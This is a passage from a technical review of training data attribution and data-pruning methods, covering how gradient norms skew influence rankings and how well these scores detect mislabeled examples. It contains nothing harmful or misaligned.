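Outliers that recur only because the scores multiply by gradient length should disappear under a method that doesn't use gradients. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) includes one such method, datamodels, in a comparison on photographs of dogs and fish. A datamodel is a linear regression that predicts a model's output on a query based on which examples the model was trained on. It is fitted using many models trained on random subsets of the data. The regression weight of a training example estimates the average effect of including it.

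The images that appeared on the most lists usually had high losses, whether the lists came from datamodels, influence functions or TracIn. Many were hard even for a person to classify. With ten examples per list, the lists for two random queries shared on average 16 percent of their combined entries under influence functions, 10 percent under datamodels and 6 percent under RelatIF. Gradient length therefore seems not to be the only cause of the recurrence, although it may explain part of the gap between influence functions and datamodels.

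Normalization can also push relevant examples down the rankings. Nematov and colleagues relabeled text messages according to simple rules, such as marking every French message as spam, and checked that the model had learned them. For queries covered by a rule, the same rule covered 76 to 82 percent of the training messages listed by influence functions, but only 20 to 30 percent of those listed by RelatIF. Messages covered by a rule tended to have high losses, and RelatIF ranks such examples lower. The test may favor influence functions, since a method that returned the same rule-related messages for every query would also score well. Even so, a high-loss example can be the right one to return. *AIDE* (2024) points out that an outlier can be extremely useful for explaining another outlier.

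### Do different scores pick the same examples?

Data-pruning scores are easy to compare because they give each example one number instead of a separate influence on each query. They are usually compared by rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the examples in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other.

Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, found two groups of scores on CIFAR-10, with little correlation between the groups. After some training, GraNd correlated strongly with EL2N and with forgetting counts, which record how often the model goes from classifying an example correctly to getting it wrong. Before any training, GraNd was useless for pruning and correlated strongly with the input norm, the length of the vector of pixel values. The high-gradient-norm outliers in an untrained network are therefore mostly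 images with large pixel values, but a few epochs later they are mostly images that are hard for the network to classify.

The agreement between GraNd and EL2N is weak confirmation, because both depend on the length of the error vector. Forgetting counts are more independent, though they also depend on the model's mistakes. The images that Paul and colleagues displayed fit this pattern: those with the highest EL2N scores were blurry, taken from strange angles or set against unexpected backgrounds, and those with the lowest were typical views of their class.

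In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) compared a wider range of scores on CIFAR-10, most of them averaged over 40 training runs. Every pair of scores had a rank correlation above 0.6, and one component accounted for about 85 percent of the variation. They interpret this component as a common notion of difficulty.

The ranks of individual images were much less reliable. When Kwok and colleagues averaged each score over five runs and repeated this with five other runs, the median image moved by 1,500 to 5,000 places, or 3 to 10 percent of the dataset. Scores generally varied most for the hardest images, so a ranking from a few runs is least precise for the outliers. Scores also depended on the network design, and the scores of eight sensitive images were usually enough to tell two designs apart. Those images were visibly harder than the ones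 whose scores stayed the same. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) reports that five attribution methods were also unstable, and influence functions extremely so.

Agreement also depends on when one computes the scores. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) found that six difficulty scores ranked CIFAR-10 images similarly, but that the training loss of one network after 180 epochs no longer correlated with the other scores. The paper suggests this happened because the network had memorized the images, so almost no loss remained to rank them by.

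### Gradient scores and memorization

The memorization score is more relevant to the question of real influence because it measures a counterfactual effect. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the increase in the probability that a model predicts an example's label correctly when the example is in the training set. If EL2N or GraNd predicted this score well, one could infer an example's effect on its own prediction without retraining many models.

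The evidence conflicts on whether these rankings correlate with memorization. Paul and colleagues state that memorization scores do not correlate with GraNd, EL2N or forgetting counts, but their comparison in Appendix G covers only EL2N, on 1,015 images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) cites a 2022 result showing a rank correlation of 0.78 between EL2N and memorization.

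A small sample could explain the difference if it covers a narrow range. If the 1,015 images all had high memorization scores, a correlation across the full dataset could disappear among them, just as height is a poor predictor of weight among very tall people despite being clearly related to it in the whole population. But even a correlation of 0.78 would concern only an image's effect on its own prediction, so it would not show that images with high EL2N scores influence predictions for anything else.

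### Attribution methods for language models

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods for attributing outputs to training documents. The methods variously use gradients, a model's internal states, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) from a separate model, or only shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models on each of five datasets and compared the methods on 1,000 random documents for each pairing of model and dataset.

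Rankings from different types of method correlated weakly, and gradient and embedding rankings had almost no correlation. Gradient methods agreed somewhat better with one another, but correcting for curvature could still reorder the examples so much that little correlation remained.

Schoenegger and Roth tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method ranked higher for the same query. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, and only pairs of methods of the same type consistently exceeded 75 percent. They conclude that such methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents even when their full rankings do not correlate.

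However, two methods can disagree and still score well on the prediction test. The test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a completely reversed ranking would count as perfectly predictable. Kendall's $\tau$, one of the reported measures of rank correlation, is the share of the same kind of pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. An accuracy of 75 percent therefore corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 0.5 or −0.5. If the average $\tau$ is near zero, the two methods probably rank documents similarly for some queries and in roughly the opposite order for others. A document that one method lists as helpful could then be harmful according to the other.

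Scaling all gradients to the same length seems to have mattered less. The study singled out the raw and rescaled versions for their high agreement, which suggests that direction matters more than length for an ordinary document. But a random sample of 1,000 documents contains few extreme outliers, so length could still decide which documents rank first in a large training set.

### Near copies at the top

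The top of a list may also repeat the same information. An earlier paper, *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), examined the short lists that a user might see. For one query, the top five training examples included several with nearly identical prompts. Because near copies can replace one another, a highly ranked example need not have a large counterfactual effect.

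The researchers scored each list by how well a weighted average of its examples' gradients, with no negative weights, reproduced the query's gradient. A score of 0 decibels means that the average does no better than a gradient of all zeros, and every 10 decibels below that means ten times the squared error. The test used three small language models, 1,000 queries and about 87,000 training examples. The lists of the ten examples that two gradient methods ranked as most influential scored about −22 and −23 decibels, worse than the −2.6 for ten random examples, even though the researchers had normalized the gradients before ranking to reduce the effect of their length.

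Redundancy or irrelevance alone can't explain the low scores. At −22 decibels, the error is about 13 times as long as a typical query's gradient. The weights add up to 1, so if none of the mixed gradients were longer than the query's, the error would be at most twice that length. The lists must therefore contain gradients at least 12 times as long as a typical query's. The ten *least* influential examples scored −0.14, better than random, presumably because their gradients are so short that their mixture is close to zero.

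Examples with high gradient norms reached the top of the rankings even after normalization, which removes the norm's direct effect on the ranking. Something else may have kept them there, perhaps a gradient direction that many of them share with the queries.

Choosing ten examples from the top hundred to cover as many different gradients as possible raised the score by about 3 decibels, which halves the squared error. This gain would be expected if the original lists were redundant, but the new lists still scored far below random ones. A search for training examples that shared words with the query scored 22 decibels above zero. The data therefore contained examples whose gradients could closely reproduce the query's, but the gradient methods did not rank them first.

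### Appearance and effect

Whether the examples in these lists look relevant is a poor guide to their effects. In the MNIST retraining check, deleting the query's nearest neighbors, the training images most similar to it, raised its loss by 0.0048 on average. That is less than half the increase from deleting the outliers that influence functions ranked first, although the standard errors are wide.

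These studies did not retrain the CIFAR-10 network or the language models without the top-ranked examples. When an outlier tops the lists for fifty queries, we therefore can't tell from the lists whether it really affects all fifty or whether its large gradient norm magnified a small error in each cosine similarity.

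## What enlarges a gradient besides an example's content

The same picture or text can have a large gradient in one setting and a small one in another. The gradient's norm changes with the size of the input, the length of the answer, the noise level in an image generator and the design of the network, while the format of an answer changes the gradient's direction. If one of these factors raises an example's position in a ranking, that position is poor evidence about the example's content. It can still reflect a real effect, because a larger gradient changes the model more during training.

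### Input size

In the original 2021 version of their paper, Paul and colleagues reported that GraNd worked even before training. They scored the images using networks with random parameters, kept the images with the highest scores and trained new networks on them. These networks were significantly more accurate than networks trained on a random subset, and in some cases competitive with networks trained on all the data. Paul and colleagues concluded that even an untrained network contains a surprising amount of information about the structure of the classification problem, but some reviewers were skeptical.

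The paper's senior author later gave a talk at the University of Oxford, where Kirsch suggested that the scores might largely follow the input norm. A linear classifier shows why. It multiplies the pixel values $x$ by a matrix and turns the results into probabilities $p$ for $C$ classes. The features in the last-layer formula are then the pixels themselves, so

$$\|g\| = \|p - y\|\,\|x\|$$

where $p - y$ is the error vector. Before training, the classifier gives every class a probability of roughly $1/C$. The error vector then has length $\sqrt{1-1/C}$, which is 0.95 for ten classes, whatever the image shows and whatever its label is. The only thing left to distinguish one image from another is $\|x\|$. Changing the label from cat to dog leaves the score the same, so a mislabeled image can't stand out.

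Deep networks don't follow this formula exactly, but the strong correlation that Kirsch found on CIFAR-10 held in three implementations. If the 2021 result was right, the input norm would be an excellent pruning score that takes almost no compute.

Kirsch retrained networks on the images with the largest input norms and on those with the highest GraNd scores at initialization. Neither set beat a random subset, and in one implementation the high-GraNd set did worse. But GraNd scores from epoch 20 of 200 did about as well as the 2021 paper had reported for scores at initialization.

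Kirsch could not run the original software, which was too old for the available hardware. Paul and colleagues reproduced their original results on a cloud machine with an old system image. Kirsch then found a bug in Flax, the library they had used. Their code was supposed to load the checkpoint from step 0, the untrained network, but Flax's loading function treated step 0 as if no step had been specified and loaded the latest checkpoint. The supposedly untrained networks had therefore already been trained. Flax's developers fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and colleagues didn't know about it and had not rerun their experiments with a newer version.

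The corrected paper, which replaces the published one, states that GraNd scores at initialization do not perform well and that the earlier conclusions about pruning before training were wrong. The results for scores computed after some training still stand.

The corrected result is a fairly clear case of a high gradient norm without a matching benefit. An image with large pixel values changes an untrained network's weights more in the first step, but a network trained on such images is no more accurate than one trained on random images. An individual image could still affect its own prediction or a few others without changing average accuracy much.

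### Answer length

A language model's loss on an answer is usually the average of its losses on the answer's tokens, which are words or parts of words. The gradient is then the average of the token gradients, and averages of many varied vectors tend to be short because the differences cancel. Suppose each token's gradient is a shared part $\mu$, determined for example by the topic, plus independent noise with an expected squared length of $\sigma^2$. For an answer of $T$ tokens,

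$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

If the shared part has length 1 and the noise has length 10, the typical gradient norm is about 10 for a one-token answer and about 1.4 for a 100-token answer, even though the topic contributes equally to both.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) suggested this model in *LESS* but doubted that the noise is independent, because the words in a text are related. Later measurements support this doubt. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the norm falls roughly as $1/\log T$, so it halves from 10 to 100 tokens, whereas independent noise could reduce it by a factor of up to 3.2. If neighboring tokens have partly similar gradients, less of the noise cancels and the norm falls more slowly.

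Panigrahi and colleagues wanted to predict which large teacher model should write the math solutions for training a small model. They corrected for length by multiplying each gradient by $\log T$. This is reasonable for worked solutions, but it would give every one-token answer a gradient of zero, since $\log 1 = 0$. Even with the correction, the average squared norm mainly distinguished families of teacher models on one set of school math problems. It didn't track how well the small model learned when the researchers varied the randomness of the teacher's writing. Some of the remaining norm may therefore reflect a teacher's style.

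Xia and colleagues used the cosine instead in LESS, their data-selection method. LESS compares the gradient of each candidate example with the gradients of a few examples from a target task and keeps the top 5 percent. The plain dot product favored short answers because their gradients were longer. Their update steps were also longer under Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. Xia and colleagues tested both the dot product and the cosine on a pool of about 270,000 examples. The table gives the benchmark score after training on the selected data, with the average length of that data in parentheses.

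| Target benchmark | Random selection | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TydiQA (short answers found in a passage) | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH (problems with written reasoning) | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

The dot product selected very short examples for all three benchmarks, including the one that requires written reasoning, and on two of them it did slightly worse than random selection. For BBH, the cosine selected examples about as long as the pool average and scored 4.1 points higher than the dot product. The larger gradient norms of short answers were therefore a poor guide to their usefulness.

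Only some tokens in an answer help with the target task, so Xia and colleagues would prefer to select individual tokens, but this required too much computation for large models. They do not blame the influence formula itself.

Whether a short answer's large gradient reflects real influence also depends on how training averages the loss. Suppose a batch contains a one-token answer and a 99-token answer. If training first averages within each answer, each gets half the weight, and the one-token answer does tend to move the model more. If training averages over all 100 tokens, the one-token answer gets only 1 percent of the weight. A score that uses the average loss within each answer would then give it 50 times the weight it had in training.

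The cosine removes any effect that length has through the norm, but a later study still found that influence was related to length. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the LESS score to select data for seven benchmarks at once. Average influence was highest for MMLU, which has the shortest answers, even though the training data resembled MMLU less than it resembled BBH. LESS therefore selected many examples for their influence on MMLU. But when it selected 10 or 15 percent of the data, the trained model scored slightly lower on MMLU than a model trained on random data (64.7 compared with 64.9, and 64.6 compared with 65.1). These gaps are small enough to be chance, but they are no evidence that the high scores helped.

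Across six of the seven benchmarks, average influence and answer length had a correlation of −0.769, but the seventh, a test of following instructions, did not fit the pattern. This is weak evidence because, if the two were unrelated, six points would still produce a correlation at least this strong about 7 percent of the time. Across individual queries the correlation was only −0.083, and there was no clear negative relationship within any benchmark.

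Length itself is therefore probably not the cause. Under the token-noise model, a longer answer should align better with other gradients, not worse, because it averages away more noise. A more likely cause is something that differs between benchmarks and tends to go with length, such as the form of the answer.

Dai and colleagues' remedy doesn't require knowing the cause. For each query, they subtract the mean of its scores and divide by their standard deviation, so no query dominates just because its scores are large. When they selected 10 percent of the data, this step raised the average benchmark score from 45.0 to 45.6, compared with 44.9 for random selection. Also comparing each candidate with the examples already selected raised it to 46.0.

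### Noise level in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. It learns to do this by predicting the noise added to training images. The amount of noise depends on a number called the timestep, often between 1 and 1,000, and higher timesteps mean more noise. Training draws a new random timestep each time it uses an image.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, extended TracIn to these models and found that the gradient norm depends heavily on the timestep. They trained a model on 10,000 artworks, half Post-Impressionist and half Japanese ukiyo-e prints. Gradient norms tended to be larger at later timesteps, and any single image's gradient norm followed a similar pattern when they varied only its timestep. They noticed nothing visually unusual about the images with the largest and smallest norms.

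For 50 random images, they also measured the distance between the timestep drawn in training and the one that would have produced the image's largest gradient. At one checkpoint, the rank correlation between this distance and the image's position in a ranking by norm was 0.7. An image could therefore rank high in large part because of the timestep that happened to be drawn for it.

Next, they took 500 images with almost no estimated influence on a test image and recomputed their scores using each image's highest-norm timestep. The images rose an average of 4,287 places out of 10,000. Because these images started near the bottom of the ranking, they would have risen by almost 5,000 places if the new timesteps had simply shuffled it at random. The experiment shows that the ranks are very unstable, but showing that long gradients in particular raise them would require comparing the highest-norm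 timestep with a randomly chosen one.

The long gradients were real in that training took those steps. But the timestep is chosen at random, and an image that drew a high-norm timestep in one run would probably draw a different one at the same point in another. Over hundreds of epochs, these differences should largely average out. TracIn, however, typically uses only 3 to 20 checkpoints, so a single random draw may represent a long stretch of training. Xie and colleagues observed that a long gradient at one checkpoint could be enough to rank an image among the most influential for most test images.

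Their correction, Diffusion-ReTrac, divides the training gradient and the query's gradient each by its own length, which limits the effect of outliers much as RelatIF does. For a model of celebrity faces, the correction raised the share of distinct images in the top-ten lists for 16 test images from 31 to 96 percent. The share rose from 29 to 81 percent for the artworks and from 73 to 86 percent for CIFAR-10. These figures measure how much the lists differ, and lists of randomly picked images would also differ.

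Dividing by the whole norm also removes the part that comes from the image. Xie and colleagues tried to keep that part by computing every image's norm at the same timestep and using the differences to decide how strongly to normalize each image. The results fell between those of plain TracIn and full normalization. Xie and colleagues saw no convincing improvement and kept the simpler method, so their work doesn't show how much of a high norm comes from the image and how much from the timestep.

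### Network design

Many image classifiers use batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training. For each channel of a layer, it takes the values $z$ from all the images in a batch, subtracts their mean $m$ and divides by their standard deviation $s$. It then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$\hat z = \gamma\,\frac{z-m}{s} + \beta$$

Backpropagation through the layer multiplies the gradient by roughly $\gamma/s$. If this ratio is 3, then for the same error, the gradient for the parameters before the layer is about three times as long as it would be without the layer.

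Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, mislabeled 1 or 5 percent of the images in four datasets and trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether they used batch normalization. After training, the mislabeled images had clearly larger gradient norms in the networks with batch normalization than in those without it, and they also stood out more from the correctly labeled images.

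The network's design lengthened the gradient for a given error, so a difference in loss does not explain this result. Batch normalization made the networks fit wrong labels faster, and a lower loss usually means a shorter gradient, so the norms should have been smaller. When Doan and colleagues compared images with the same loss, averaged over training on CIFAR-10, the hard images still had longer gradients with batch normalization.

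They explain the effect with a simplified single-channel network. An image that the network has not yet fitted, and whose value is far from the batch mean, pushes $\gamma$ up but has little effect on $s$, which depends mostly on the typical images. In a batch of 256, an image five standard deviations from the mean accounts for only about 10 percent of the variance. The ratio $\gamma/s$ therefore tends to grow while outliers remain unfitted. The larger ratio also applies to typical images, but the network already classifies most of those correctly, so their errors are too small for it to matter.

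The ratio acts twice in each training step, once when the error travels back to the parameters and once when the changed parameters alter the output. Compared with the same network without batch normalization, the model's support for the outlier's label grows faster by a factor of about

$$\Big(\frac{\gamma}{s}\Big)^2\Big(1-\frac{1+t^2}{B}\Big)^2$$

Here $t$ is the outlier's distance from the mean in standard deviations and $B$ is the batch size. The approximation assumes that the outlier's input is nearly perpendicular to the other inputs and that those inputs contribute little. The second factor is less than 1 because the outlier shifts the batch's mean and standard deviation, which slightly weakens its step. With a ratio of 3, the image five standard deviations away gains support about 7.3 times as fast.

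In this case, larger gradients went together with larger counterfactual effects. Doan and colleagues trained models on different subsets of the data and compared the predictions for each mislabeled image between models trained with and without it. Including the image changed its prediction by a consistently large amount in networks with batch normalization, while the changes varied much more in networks that lacked it. Batch normalization thus made the network depend more on these images, at least for predictions about the images themselves.

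Batch normalization also makes the gradient norm partly arbitrary. Doubling all the parameters of a layer just before batch normalization leaves the network's output unchanged, because normalization cancels the change in scale, but it halves the gradient for those parameters. Suppose example A's gradient has norm 4 in this layer and 1 in the rest of the network, while example B's has norms 1 and 3. A has the larger total norm, 4.1 compared with 3.2. After the doubling, A's norm is 2.2 and B's is 3.0, so B ranks first. The norm therefore depends on how the network is parameterized as well as on the function it computes.

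An example's gradient in such a network also depends on the rest of its batch, since the other images help determine $m$ and $s$. Doan and colleagues point out that no per-example gradient is therefore independent of the batch. The same image can have a larger gradient in one batch than in another, even with identical parameters.

### Answer format

The causes described so far all act at least partly through the gradient's norm, so dividing by the norm removes some of their effect. This division doesn't change the gradient's direction, so any bias in direction remains. Answer format appears to cause such a bias in language models.

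Kim and colleagues separated format from content by rewriting the same questions in different formats. They used seven formats for each of five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, school math, science and predicting the output of computer code. Two formats were true/false and yes/no questions, four were multiple choice with four options, labeled differently in each (A–D or 1–4, for example), and one required an answer in JSON, a structured data format. Any two of the resulting 35 datasets could share a benchmark, a type of format, both or neither.

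They computed the gradients of 64 examples from each dataset and averaged the cosines between those gradients and the ones from every other dataset. They left out the parameters that store individual words so that datasets wouldn't look similar just because their answers shared words.

Individual gradients are noisy, and noise lowers the average cosine between two datasets' gradients even when the datasets have the same underlying direction. Kim and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the average cosine by $\sqrt{c_A c_B}$, where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average cosines within each dataset. If these are 0.2 and 0.05, the divisor is 0.1, and a measured cosine of 0.04 becomes 0.4. The corrected value estimates how well the underlying directions of the two datasets align. The gradients of two individual examples usually align much less.

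Gradients from different benchmarks with the same type of format had a corrected cosine of about 0.4. Gradients from the same benchmark in different types of format had a cosine near 0.0, about the same as for datasets that shared neither benchmark nor format type. So two versions of the same math question, one asking for a letter and the other for true or false, produced less similar gradients than a math question and a science question that both asked for a letter. The pattern held in eight models from four families, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. It also held from early in pretraining through later fine-tuning.

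Changing the format also changes part of the task. Judging whether a proposed answer is true is different from choosing among four answers, even if both require the same fact, and this difference may explain some of the missing alignment. The comparison covers only short English question-answering tasks, so it may not apply to essays or long conversations.

Kim and colleagues then examined the data that LESS had selected for its three target benchmarks, 13,533 examples for each. They sorted the examples by answer format with simple rules, which agreed with human labels in 27 of 30 test cases. For MMLU, which asks for a letter, LESS had selected letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool. It had selected written reasoning at 2.4 times its share for BBH, and short answers at 1.9 times their share for TydiQA. A broader definition of written reasoning reduced the BBH figure to 1.7 but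 did not change the overall pattern.

Letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the MMLU selection as in the pool, but they made up only 0.9 percent of the pool, so they were still only about 3 percent of the selection. The share of long answers changed more, falling from 68 percent of the pool to roughly 14 percent of the selection. Most of the rest must have been other short answers. This fits the earlier measurements by Xia and colleagues, in which the examples selected for MMLU were still very short after they switched to the cosine.

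Xia and colleagues had interpreted similar patterns as a sign that LESS finds the right skills. For a Bengali question about a passage, methods based on shared words or on the model's internal states selected Bengali examples of other tasks, while LESS selected an English example that also asked a question about a passage. LESS was matching more than language, but the English example shared both the skill and the answer format with the Bengali one, so we can't tell from this case which of the two it matched. In the rewritten benchmarks, which separate the two, format mattered far more.

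Format may also help explain why, even after normalization, high-norm examples stayed at the top of the language-model rankings that Schoenegger and Roth examined. Short answers tend to have gradients with large norms, and answers in the same format tend to have gradients that point in similar directions. If many of the queries also had short answers, short training examples could rank high by cosine similarity alone.

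An influence score that depends on format can still predict a real effect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training data in the same format as a benchmark often improves performance on it, and they question the usual interpretation of LESS rather than its measured gains. In the original experiments, models trained on data selected with the cosine scored 2.6 to 3.7 points higher than models trained on random data. Deleting the selected examples might therefore lower the MMLU score even if they taught the model none of the facts that MMLU tests. Kim and colleagues suggest converting all the training data to a single format before selection, to see whether the selection then depends more on content and whether the trained model improves.

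## Tests with planted errors and known sources

Researchers can judge a ranking more easily if they know beforehand which examples belong at the top. To know this, they can plant wrong labels or malicious examples in the training data, or choose queries whose sources they can identify. In such tests, a large gradient norm is a good sign of an isolated wrong label but a poor guide to planted attacks and the sources of facts. Methods that divide out the norm find those attacks and sources more reliably.

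### Wrong labels

The usual test starts with data whose labels are mostly correct. Researchers change a known share of the labels, rank the examples by score, and count how many changed labels a person would find by checking from the top of the ranking. Checking in random order would find, on average, 20 percent of them in the first 20 percent of the data.

Garima and colleagues tested TracIn this way on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on the correct labels, changed 10 percent of the labels to whichever wrong class the network considered most likely, and trained again. They then ranked the images by self-influence at checkpoints throughout training. The first 20 percent of the ranking contained more than 80 percent of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50 percent for influence functions and for representer points, an attribution method based on the last layer. Correcting the labels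 found with TracIn also raised test accuracy more than correcting those found with the other methods.

Still, at least half of the top-ranked images had correct labels. The top 20 percent of the self-influence ranking contained 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, and between 4,000 and 5,000 of those had wrong labels. That is a rate of 40 to 50 percent, compared with 10 percent (5,000 images) in the whole training set.

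The network fitted 99.6 percent of its training labels, so it must have fitted at least 96 percent of the wrong ones. Most of the mislabeled images therefore probably had small gradients by the end of training. TracIn may have done better partly because it also used earlier checkpoints, while the other two methods used only the finished network.

Later results support this explanation. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) gave random labels to 20 percent of a sample of MNIST digits and ranked the digits by self-influence. They measured average precision, which is 100 percent if all the wrong labels are at the top and about 20 percent if the order is random.

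| Training | TracIn, last checkpoint | TracIn, ten checkpoints | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 94.0 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| 100 epochs | 39.9 | 72.1 | 43.6 |
| 100 epochs, with a penalty on large parameters | 97.9 | 99.0 | 87.3 |

After 100 epochs without the penalty, the network had overfitted, and the gradients of the wrong labels no longer stood out at the end of training. The scores fell even though the effect they are supposed to estimate had probably grown, since the network had fitted those labels more closely.

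An example can also have a high score without any effect on the model. Schioppa and colleagues trained a translation model on clean German–English sentence pairs. They then took 4,096 of the pairs, shuffled the English sentences of 256 of them, and ranked all 4,096 by self-influence. The best method found the shuffled pairs with an average precision of 54.4 percent, compared with about 6 percent for a random order. The model had never trained on the shuffled pairs, so they could not have influenced it. They scored high because they did not fit what the model had learned from other data. A high score can therefore help find a wrong label, but it doesn't establish that the example changed the model.

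Researchers can also find wrong labels without computing gradients. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, used the raw scores that a network gives each class before it converts them into probabilities. If $v_i^{(t)}$ is the score for class $i$ after epoch $t$ and $y$ is the labeled class, the area under the margin is

$$\text{AUM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(v_y^{(t)} - \max_{i\neq y} v_i^{(t)}\Big)$$

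This is the average difference between the labeled class's score and the highest score among the other classes. For an image of a bird labeled "dog", the average is usually negative. Training on other birds raises the image's score for "bird", and for much of training this outweighs the effect of the one mislabeled image.

To choose a cutoff, Pleiss and colleagues assigned some training images to an invented extra class. Those labels were certain to be wrong, so their margins indicated how low a mislabeled image's margin tends to be. They also stopped training before the first reduction in the learning rate to keep the network from memorizing the errors. When they flipped many labels at random, the method identified mislabeled images with precision and recall both at least 90 percent. All the methods they compared performed worst when few labels were flipped and there were many classes.

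A ranking by Shapley value puts wrong labels at the opposite end, as its definition implies. Ghorbani and Zou checked examples starting with the least valuable and found the mislabeled ones early in all three of their datasets, each with a different type of model. They also added white noise to 10 percent of 1,000 photographs of dogs and fish, and the value of the noisy photographs fell as the noise increased.

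The two rankings are compatible. Training on a wrong label lowers the loss on that label but tends to make the model worse on other examples, and self-influence measures only the first effect.

Ghorbani and Zou also ranked examples by their leave-one-out value. This ranking found wrong labels reasonably well for logistic regression, but did about as well as random checking for the other two models. Leave-one-out is the most direct measure of a counterfactual effect on performance, yet it was the weaker detector, probably because the randomness of training easily hides the small effect of deleting one example. Success at finding wrong labels is therefore a poor measure of how well a method estimates counterfactual effects.

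A small experiment shows the difference between finding errors and improving a model. In *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 250 points in two interlocking crescents, 20 of which had the wrong label. They flagged outliers with a threshold on the gradient norm and, separately, with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and flags the points that become separated after only a few splits. The isolation forest uses the whole gradient, so direction matters as well as length.

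| Method | Points sorted correctly into clean and mislabeled | Test accuracy after removing flagged points |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 90% |
| Gradient norm | 98% | 87% |
| Isolation forest | 96% | 96% |

A method that flagged nothing would have classified 92 percent of the points correctly, while several established methods managed only 82 percent. The norm threshold made 5 mistakes and the isolation forest made 10, but the network was much more accurate when the points flagged by the isolation forest were removed. Perhaps the norm threshold removed correctly labeled points near the boundary between the crescents, which the network needed to place that boundary. With only 100 test points, the drop from 90 to 87 percent could easily be chance, though the gap between 87 and 96 percent is less likely to be.

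### Human mistakes and rare examples

Errors are also common in data that nobody has tampered with. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that an average of at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and people checked them.

Human labeling errors are probably harder to find than random flips, because people are more likely to mislabel pictures that are hard to tell apart, while a random flip often gives a clear picture an obviously wrong label. In the earlier example of a network that was 98 percent sure of a cat, changing the label to dog made the gradient about 57 times as long. If a network gives 50 percent to cat and 49 percent to dog, the same change lengthens the error vector only from 0.70 to 0.71, so the gradient norm contains almost no information about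 which label is correct.

Consistent mistakes are even harder to detect. If annotators give the same wrong label to every picture of a certain kind, a network can learn the mistake as a rule. Each picture then has a low loss and a small gradient, because similar pictures have the same label. Random flips rarely produce such a consistent pattern. Garima and colleagues changed labels to the most likely wrong class, which is more realistic than flipping them at random, but they still changed each label separately.

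Rare or difficult examples with correct labels also rank high. When Schioppa and colleagues ranked the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, by self-influence, the top tenth included mislabeled photographs and cluttered scenes with several objects. In the lowest tenth, the labeled object usually filled most of the picture. The area under the margin has the same weakness. In CIFAR-100 with 40 percent of the labels flipped, it was negative for up to 40 percent of the correctly labeled images.

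Atypical examples and noise need different treatment. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a lobster hidden by a busy background, for which the model needs better features or more varied training images. The survey calls separating atypical examples from noise an underappreciated problem, and warns that confusing them can lead a model to overfit the noise and underfit the real variety within a class.

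A fairer test would plant both atypical and mislabeled examples. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) describes datasets with 60 percent typical, 20 percent atypical and 20 percent mislabeled examples. In one version, each typical example appears twice and each atypical example once, so the difference in frequency is known exactly. Another version chooses the atypical examples by a score for how consistent they are with the rest of the data. A detector that works only by finding unusual examples would flag both the atypical and the mislabeled groups, and the atypical ones would count as false alarms. But the wrong labels are random, so the test doesn't cover the mistakes people tend to make.

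The share of wrong labels also matters. As an illustration with invented detection rates, suppose a dataset has 100,000 examples, of which 5,000 are rare but correct, and a detector flags 90 percent of wrong labels, 40 percent of rare examples and 1 percent of ordinary ones.

| | 20% wrong labels (planted) | 3% wrong labels (natural) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels flagged | 18,000 | 2,700 |
| Rare examples flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 |
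| Ordinary examples flagged | 750 | 920 |
| Share of flagged examples with wrong labels | 87% | 48% |

The share of flagged examples that really have wrong labels is 87 percent in the planted test but less than half when the same detector is used on the natural data. If it also found only half of the human labeling mistakes, that share would fall to 34 percent. Deleting everything it flagged would then remove more rare examples than wrong labels.

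The translation test is a real example. Besides average precision, Schioppa and colleagues reported a 93.8 percent probability that a mismatched pair ranks above a correct one. Even with this high probability, an average of about 238 of the 3,840 correct pairs ranked above each mismatched pair, almost as many as the 256 mismatched pairs in the whole set.

Some evidence suggests that these methods find natural errors. In a collection of 100 million sentence pairs from the web, one pair with high self-influence matched "View Public Profile" with "The time now is 01:18 pm." Both sides were in English, although one should have been German. A model trained on the 10% of pairs with the lowest self-influence translated much better than one trained on all of them.

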